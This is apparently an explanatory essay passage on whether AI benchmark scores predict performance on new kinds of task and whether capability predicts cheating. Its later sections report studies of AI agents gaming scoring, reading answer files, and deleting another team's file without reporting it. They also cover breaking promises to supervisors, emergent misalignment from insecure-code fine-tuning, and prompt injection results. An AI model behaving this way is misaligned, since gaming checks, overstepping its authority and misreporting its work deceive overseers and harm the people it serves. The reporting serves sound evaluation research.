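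Extra data can make a wrong conclusion look more certain. The three steps have two possible answers, 39.2% and 33.0%. If the truth is 33.0% and an evaluator fits the standard model, the confidence interval narrows around 39.2% as the data accumulate. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the probability that a lower confidence limit calculated this way is below the truth tends to zero. In Gierjatowicz and colleagues' local volatility models, more vanilla quotes likewise narrowed the lookback's price range towards a value that was too high.

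Another difference is that benchmarks have no equivalent of the martingale condition or of arbitrage. In the two-date market, the martingale condition cut the upper limit on the knock-out call from 6 to 1, and a bank could enforce that limit with a hedge. The chain bounds use only the rules of probability, and they apply because success on the chain consists of success on the steps. An arithmetic benchmark and a contract law test are not connected in this way, and nobody can profit from a model whose scores on them seem inconsistent.

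The last difference is that AI models are easier to test directly. A pricing model imitates a market whose joint distribution nobody can observe, and history supplies only one path for each period, so a bank can't rerun 2008 to find out how often a barrier would have been hit. An AI model is itself the thing people want to know about, so once somebody has written the new test, they can run the model on it as often as their budget allows.

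That advantage disappears when the test doesn't exist yet, or when the system in use isn't the one tested. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, follows a typical argument from a language model's benchmark score to a legal product built on the model, then to the work after lawyers have reviewed it, and finally to the consequences for clients. The study behind each step may be sound without supplying what the next step needs. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of invented information because of how they were built. A later evaluation found invented information on more than 17% of queries.

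### Determining and predicting

One conceivable model that breaks the pattern is enough to show that scores don't determine the result on a new kind of test. Whether scores predict that result depends on the models that people actually build, so none of these arguments proves that scores are poor predictors.

Reynolds applies an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to benchmarks. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, yet nobody expects the next emerald to be blue. With a benchmark, both descriptions can be plausible. A model that passes a legal test may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with the relevant text. More questions of the same kind can't show which is true, but a task that requires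 finding the current law could.

The 20-step chains show how far the two claims can differ. Wan and colleagues tested 19 models, and 18 of them passed between 88% and 97% of single tasks. If each step of a 20-step chain succeeded at a model's single-task rate, the bounds would allow a success rate on the chain as low as zero for 11 of the 18, and would guarantee only 30% for the best, which passed 96.5% of single tasks. All 18 actually passed between 51% and 73% of the chains. Someone who knew this could make a fair guess about another model with a similar single-task score, although all the chains came from just eleven simulated worlds and other worlds might give different figures.

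Guessing a new model's score on one test from its score on another requires results on both tests from earlier models that resemble it. Old scores alone aren't enough to tell whether a new training method has changed how results on the two tests are related.

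## Do AI models with equal benchmark scores perform alike on new kinds of task?

Most new AI models are tested on dozens of the same benchmarks, so researchers can use many past results to learn how scores on different benchmarks relate. A model that does well on one capability benchmark usually does well on the others. This relationship is much weaker among models with similar scores, and their results on a new type of test can differ widely.

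### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) reports a lower average correlation, 0.45 to 0.50, between people's results on different mental tests.

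If we treat 0.68 as an ordinary correlation, knowing a model's score on one benchmark makes the typical error in predicting its score on the other only 27% smaller, because the error is multiplied by √(1 − 0.68²), or 0.73. With a correlation of 0.79, the error is 39% smaller.

The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from a wide range of years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose that a model's score on each test is its general level plus a part specific to that test, and that the specific parts have a standard deviation of 5 points. Among models from several years, general levels might have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a correlation of 20²/(20² + 5²) = 0.94. Among this year's best models, it might be only 2 points, which gives 2²/(2² + 5²) = 0.14.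 A correlation published for models from several years can therefore be much too high for someone choosing between two current models with equal scores.

### How factor analysis works

Researchers summarise these correlations with factor analysis or a close relative, principal component analysis. Both replace a model's many scores with a few numbers, called factors or components. Here is a made-up example with four models:

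| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 70 | 55 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| C | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| D | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 40 |

1. Subtract each benchmark's average from its scores. Model A is then at +25, +20 and +15. The squares of all twelve differences add up to 5,000, which is the total variation to explain.
2. Give each model one number and each benchmark one weight, and choose them so that their products explain as much of the variation as possible. In this case the numbers are +20 for A and B and −20 for C and D, and every weight is 1. The squares of the twelve products add up to 4,800, so the first factor explains 96% of the variation.
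3. Subtract those products and repeat the search on what is left. Model A still has +5 in mathematics and −5 in web search, and B has the reverse. A second factor, with weights of 1 for mathematics, 0 for coding and −1 for web search, explains the remaining 4%.

We might call the first factor general capability and the second a leaning towards mathematics, but those names are the analyst's interpretation. With real data, the analyst usually also rescales the benchmarks so that widely spread scores don't dominate, fills in missing scores, and checks whether each factor is larger than it would be in a random table of the same size.

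The factors can then predict a missing score. Suppose a new model scores 60 in coding and 75 in mathematics. Coding has no weight on the second factor, so a score 10 points above average makes the model's first number +10. Its mathematics score is 15 points above average, so its second number is +5. Its predicted web search score is therefore 40 + 10 − 5 = 45. The average and weights for web search came from the web search scores of A, B, C and D.

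A dominant first component follows from high correlations between benchmarks, so it isn't separate evidence. If n benchmarks, rescaled to equal variance, all have the same positive correlation ρ with each other, the first component must explain a share of the variance equal to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With 40 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.68, that is 69%.

### What the factors look like

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half of the variance, and its largest weights were all positive and similar in size. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which probably made the data look somewhat more regular than they are.

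The second component was only borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which an agent operates software, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the paper's title.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. A new kind of task could distinguish the two, because only a deep ability would carry over to it. Epoch AI takes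 the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

Researchers disagree on how many factors exist. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, while Ilić and Gignac found only one in 2024. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to studies that don't meet the preconditions for factor analysis, one of which is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Coverage matters because an ability that none of the benchmarks measures can't produce a factor, however much models differ in it.

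### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index keeps just one factor. It combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale by giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. Two models that have never taken the same benchmark can still be compared if both share benchmarks with a third. Epoch AI converts an index value back into expected scores with a logistic curve for each benchmark, which has the form

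expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's index value, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. If D is 150 and a is 0.1, a model at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73% and one at 170 should score 88%.

The index is built so that two models with the same value have the same expected score on every benchmark. Any difference between their actual scores counts as error.

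Epoch AI's capability scores predict at least one quite different measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Epoch AI's scores explained 75% of the variance in these estimates in test data, while scores based on a single benchmark typically explained 62%. However, Epoch AI says that correlations with METR's estimates are high partly because the data span many years.

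### Predicting a score that has been hidden

Researchers can directly test how much benchmark scores reveal by hiding some and predicting them from the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) did this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, using public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the cells in their table had a score, because no model has been tested on every benchmark.

Their method, BenchPress, first stretches the percentage scale near its ends by replacing each score s with log(s/(100 − s)). A rise from 90% to 95% then counts for nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. It then rescales each benchmark and predicts each missing score as the overall average, plus an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the benchmark, and a correction based on two factors. Each model has a value for each factor, and each benchmark has a weight. BenchPress finds these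 by repeatedly solving for the weights with the values held fixed, then for the values with the weights held fixed. Two factors gave the smallest errors on hidden scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's scores in a table of benchmark results, then predicted the missing scores. The median error was 4.6 points. When two models' real scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

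Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only data from models released earlier and some of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points when they revealed one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last two figures understate the prediction error, because they count each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are revealed, the median of the 25 errors is the third-smallest of the 15 errors on scores they actually predicted.

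A median also ignores how large the worst errors are. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) applied a different method to the same scores and measured root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. With 15 of a model's scores revealed, the error was 0.91 in standardised units. That is only 23% lower than the 1.18 from a conventional statistical method, which did about as well as guessing each benchmark's average. Together with the low median error, this suggests that most predictions are close but some are far off.

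Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden benchmark scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error fell from 4.7 points to 3.5 when they revealed the names of the models and benchmarks. With the names, GPT-5.5 may have reasoned about what each benchmark requires, or it may simply have remembered published scores.

These studies mostly use results that companies chose to publish, from tests run under different conditions. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran the tests themselves. They tested eight models from three companies on 54 benchmarks, with each model in two harnesses (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions). A single factor again explained most of the variation in scores. They picked 12 of the benchmarks, and each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one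 of those 12.

The exceptions were FinanceAgent and LAB-Bench, specialised tests of financial and biology research, whose scores were hard to predict from scores on the other benchmarks. Difficulty doesn't explain this, since some difficult benchmarks were easy to predict. The analysis covered only eight models, so these patterns could change when new models are added.

In all these experiments, earlier or similar models had already taken the benchmark whose scores the researchers hid. So the results show that we can predict how a new model will do on an old test, including one from a different category than the tests it has taken. The method can't do this for a test that no model has taken, because nobody knows that test's average or weights. In the made-up example, it couldn't predict web search scores if the web search column were empty. An analyst could assume that the new test resembles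 an old one, but that is the assumption in doubt.

### Models trained in the same way

The classic evidence on the other side comes from models that should have been nearly identical. In 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reported an experiment with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The researchers trained it 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines settings such as the network's starting values. They then gave all 50 versions stress tests, such as pixelated photographs and ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. They did the same with 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier. These versions shared a starting point and differed only in the last stage of training.

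| Test | ResNet-50 average | ResNet-50 standard deviation | BiT average | BiT standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 versions scored almost equally on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied about 24 times as much. The small differences on ordinary photographs barely predicted which version would do best on altered ones. Versions with the same accuracy also made different mistakes. On average, a pair gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

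The table also supports a more encouraging reading of this experiment, which people often cite as proof that equal scores mean little. BiT did better than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and on every stress test, so the large difference in ordinary scores was informative even though the tiny differences weren't. Most of the 50 versions scored between 15% and 25% on pixelated photographs, so anyone who had tested one or two of them could have made a fair guess about the next. Without any results on pixelated photographs, though, nobody could have predicted from a score of 75.9% that accuracy would fall to about 20%.

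Language models showed the same effect, in one case much more strongly. In 2019, Tom McCoy and two colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. In many of the training examples where the sentences shared words, the answer was "yes", so a copy could do well by answering "yes" whenever the words were the same. To detect this, McCoy and colleagues used pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

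*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* repeated the experiment with five separately trained BERT models and 20 copies of each. The standard scores again fell within about one point, from 83.4% to 84.4%. Their rank correlation with scores on McCoy's test was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was higher on some other stress tests, reaching about 0.4 on sentences with spelling mistakes.

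Training a leading language model 50 times would cost too much, but compressing one is a cheap way to make near-copies. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster and uses less memory, and they check that its benchmark scores hardly change. Abhinav Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that this check can miss many changed answers. Compressed models kept almost the same accuracy while some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

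If compressing a model turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, its score stays the same, but it would do worse than the original on a new task made up mostly of questions like the first 50. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many such changes also wrote worse free-form answers. Compression isn't designed to improve a model's answers, so the 50 corrected ones are probably lucky guesses on questions the original answered with low confidence.

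### ARC-AGI-3

To find out whether the general factor is deep, Epoch AI proposed checking whether models' scores follow it on a benchmark that measures something unusual and absent from their training. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is close to such a test.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Their successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, takes one action at a time, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

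The four leading models listed in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) at its release scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, while people could solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. The contrast is less extreme than it looks, partly because the score measures efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize divides a good human player's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. ARC Prize stops the model after five times the human number, which would earn 4%, and later levels count for more than early ones. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using all its allowed actions, would score 0.04 × 1/15, or about 0.3%. Still, the models clearly failed at nearly everything beyond the easiest levels.

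The general factor couldn't have predicted these scores, because no earlier model had taken the test. It couldn't explain differences between the models afterwards either, because the scores were all so close to zero.

By the autumn, scores had spread out enough to compare. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 19 models between July and November 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks across these models works out at 0.89, higher than Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in the same category. Every model below 80% on ARC-AGI-2 scored about 10% or less on ARC-AGI-3. Yet models with similar ARC-AGI-2 scores could be far apart, as these pairs show:

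| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |

Scores on two benchmarks can have a strong rank correlation even if models with similar scores on one differ widely on the other, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. The eight models that scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 scored from 7.8% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

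Some of this difference comes from the harness rather than the models. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also uses the company's own tools for managing long tasks, such as keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The results table doesn't show which harness produced each score.

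The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in a setup that discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI ran the model in a setup that kept its reasoning and summarised older material, and announced that GPT-5.6 beat Claude Opus 5. The third and fourth rows may therefore be weak evidence about the two models. The Opus 5 row has a smaller mismatch in reasoning settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the 90.4% at the highest setting and the 30.2% at a lower one, at which the model scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

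The harness can matter more than the choice of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in both harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At low effort the adapter added 80 points, so the harness could account for part of even the 70-point gap between Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A failure in one setup doesn't prove that a model lacks the capability, if capability means what it can do when it tries. In the tests before launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built for a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

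Two models released in November allow a fairer comparison. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

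A gap of about nine points between models with equal index values is small, given that the best models had scored under 1% eight months earlier. It may also be partly due to chance. ARC Prize tests models on 55 private games, so if we treat those games as a sample from a wider population, the standard error of each score could be as much as 6 points.

The order reverses when GPT-6.2 Astra runs in an adapted setup. ARC Prize lists it at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably also with an adapter, since that is far above Fable's standard score. The better model for these games therefore depends on whether the user runs the models with their makers' own tools. Most users will, so the adapted comparison is more relevant to them, but the standard harness is better for comparing the models alone. Both comparisons fit the idea that models with the same index value perform alike, but scores of 98%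 and 100% are too close to the maximum to show much difference.

By November, ARC-AGI-3 was also no longer a new type of test. ARC Prize had published 25 of the games in March, so developers had eight months to train models on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened to the two earlier benchmarks, either deliberately or by accident. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for turning numbers into colours while solving a puzzle, although the prompt didn't contain that code. ARC Prize made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones to make such preparation less useful.

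Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rise came from practice on similar games and how much from general improvement. ARC Prize leans towards general improvement for GPT-6 Astra, which it regards as meaningful progress towards generalisation. It cites the model's tendency to turn an unfamiliar game into a compact set of rules and plan from them. In the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. If that skill is general, it should carry over to the next unfamiliar test, but if it came from practice on similar games, models that now score close to 100% could again start near zero on the next new type of test.

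## Do capability scores predict whether an AI model cheats or deceives?

Capability scores predict one another fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting behaviour, such as whether a model cheats when cheating is easy. Models with similar capability scores can cheat at very different rates, and a little extra training or a different prompt can drastically change a model's behaviour.

### Models with similar capability

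Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026, are the closest to a matched pair. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts both at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with roughly equal scores.

Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 4.1% in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. In these tests, an agent cheats if it interferes with how its work is scored, meets the goal in name while defeating its purpose, or does something outside its authority. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks to carry out as agents, and it keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one run, an agent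 had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
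| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Fable's rate is five times Astra's, but that could easily be chance. Each model had 125 runs, five for each of 25 scenarios, so Astra's 0.8% is one run and Fable's 4.1% is about five. If the two models were equally likely to cheat, each of those six runs would be equally likely to have come from either model, and a split of 5–1 or 6–0 would occur 22% of the time. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same rate as Fable. The Wilson interval for one run in 125 is 0.1% to 4.4%, so the two intervals overlap.

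The tie in capability is also only approximate. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for an earlier pair, GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A similar difference between the November models could affect cheating on software tasks.

Comparing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.8 Flash gives firmer evidence. Their scores were within five points on all three ARC-AGI benchmarks, yet Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even if the five runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, so that each model had only 25 independent results, the gap would be about four standard errors. However, the ARC-AGI benchmarks cover only puzzles and games, and ARC Prize may have tested the two models in different setups. One model could still be much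 better at the work in Gray Swan's scenarios.

The company that made a model seems to be a better guide to how often it cheats than its capability is. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Newer models, such as Opus 5.5 and the Gemini 4 models, also tend to cheat less than older ones from the same company. Their greater capability may explain this, but their makers may also have trained them harder against cheating. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked Opus 5.5 joint first on the index in October. Fable 5.2 has since scored higher, but it cheats just as often.

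### Ability and willingness

Greater capability could push cheating up or down. Suppose an agent first tries to do a task honestly and succeeds with probability h. If it fails, it finds a loophole with probability f, and then uses the loophole with probability w. Its cheating rate is

(1 − h) × f × w.

Here are three agents that are equally willing to cheat, with w = 50%:

| Agent | Succeeds honestly (h) | Finds a loophole (f) | Cheating rate |
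|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 20% | 7% |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| Strong | 95% | 90% | 2% |

The middling agent cheats most because it often gets stuck and is capable enough to find a way to cheat. The strong agent hardly ever needs to. A low rate on the tracker could therefore mean that a model avoids cheating even when it is stuck, or just that it found the tasks easy. In the second case, the model might cheat a lot on harder tasks.

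*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, comes close to measuring f and w separately. The researchers fine-tuned two fairly small models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 new types of exploit. When the prompt told the models to look for exploits, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

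The two models in this pair are matched on the ability that cheating requires, yet their conduct differs by a factor of at least five. This makes the pair a better test of whether ability determines conduct than Fable and Astra. However, both models in the pair had training meant to make them exploit flaws, which commercial models have not had.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

Scores on some tests that developers present as safety tests closely follow general capability. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis to calculate a general capability score for each model in a large group, then correlated these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was high for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which asks for moral judgements about short scenarios. It was low or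 negative for several others, including tests of social bias and of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong.

The likely reason is that a model needs knowledge to do well on the first two. To avoid repeating a health myth, it has to know the myth is false, and more capable models know more. A sycophantic model, however, may know the right answer and still agree with a user who is wrong. Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean passing off general progress in capability as progress in safety.

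Recent cheating tests don't show a simple relationship with capability. Britain's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skills, where models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something that the rules prohibited. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, an account of the study in Chinese, gives these rates:

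| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's, the opposite of Gray Swan's result for newer models. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then rose again (67, 54 and 60 runs out of 475), but these differences are well within chance. UK AISI used another AI model to detect the cheating and warns that it may have missed some. It concluded that cheating depends largely on training techniques, and not on capability alone. That is a reasonable interpretation, but five models from two companies are too few to prove it.

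Researchers in the same study also asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, which gives some evidence on honesty. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time.

A model's behaviour on one safety test doesn't necessarily predict its behaviour on another either. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The Gemini 4 models, which were mediocre on cheating, did best on this test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that 15 attacks had a 2.3% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Somebody choosing an agent to read email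 from strangers might therefore prefer Gemini, even though other models cheat less.

### When cheating raises the capability score

Comparing the conduct of equally capable models assumes that their capability scores are accurate, but cheating on a capability test can inflate a model's score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured this inflation for the security company Dreadnode by running 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and auditing every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test system's files. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold.

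Two models that each pass 40% of tasks may not be equally capable. One might solve all 40% honestly, while the other solves 20% honestly and passes another 20% by cheating. Anyone who matched them on score would then be comparing the conduct of a strong model with that of a weak one. Banks try to get clean vanilla option prices before they calibrate their models, and AI evaluators similarly need scores that don't count cheating as success.

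Estimates of how common cheating is vary widely. Kouremetis notes that NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, another set of hacking tasks. In the Dreadnode tests, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The first figure is a percentage of all logs and the second is a percentage of successful runs only, but that difference can't explain most of the gap. A low rate may mean that the evaluator didn't search thoroughly for cheating.

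Kouremetis also ran the same models on the same tasks with instructions not to cheat. The harshest version listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Nobody retrained the models between runs, so their underlying capability stayed the same. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest prompt, and the instructions sometimes increased cheating in four models.

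### Changing conduct by fine-tuning

A small amount of extra training can change how a model behaves on subjects far removed from that training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a chosen set of these, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

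To test whether training on bad code had simply damaged the model, the researchers trained another copy on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. That copy almost never gave such answers, though it should have suffered too if the flawed code had merely made the model less able. The two copies differed in whether the answers in training deceived the user.

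*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that contaminating between 1% and 5% of the training data was enough to cause dishonesty in other domains. If the rest is ordinary material, we shouldn't expect a capability benchmark to show much sign of the contamination.

*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 invented tasks that stated how the model would earn its reward. Models fine-tuned to cheat on the tasks where cheating did little harm then cheated much more on tasks where it did serious harm. Part of the increase may have come from learning how to cheat rather than from becoming more willing to, which is why EleutherAI's test with explicit instructions is useful.

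### One training run, several checkpoints

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding answers that a grader, usually automated, scores highly. The resulting model might do what its users want, or it might do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want, so we can't tell them apart by a higher score on the same test. Similarly, the tree and the coin-toss market give identical vanilla prices.

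Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created a conflict between the grader and the people the model is supposed to serve. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, which say that the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. Generate a matching set in which the two preferences are swapped.
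3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same task, without mentioning either preference, and compare what they do.

If the model follows the grader, each copy will do what its documents say the grader rewards, so the two copies will behave differently. If it follows the leadership, the difference will be reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't imitate an example.

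Højmark and colleagues first tried changing one preference at a time, but this didn't work. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style of code might infer that users liked it too, and use it for their sake. Setting two preferences against each other rules out that explanation. They then tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right target in most cases, although the model trained to please users, which had been the hardest to train, leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

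The main experiment used checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to complete the work. These are the rates at which an early and a late checkpoint broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
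|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report to regulators, and in harmless questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. In two of the four main tests, however, the increase was small or uncertain.

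Comparing the columns gives better evidence than comparing the rows that conduct can change while capability stays the same. The rows can't prove this, because the late checkpoint had more training and was presumably also more capable. The two copies in each row started as the same model and then trained on similar amounts of similar text, so they should have much the same abilities. Yet at the late checkpoint, one copy breaks its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. An ordinary coding benchmark would be unlikely to tell them apart, since both would have good reason to write working code.

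The low figure of 9% also does not mean that the second copy values honesty. The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. It became honest mainly when the documents said that honesty would earn a reward, and it might stop being honest if it learned otherwise.

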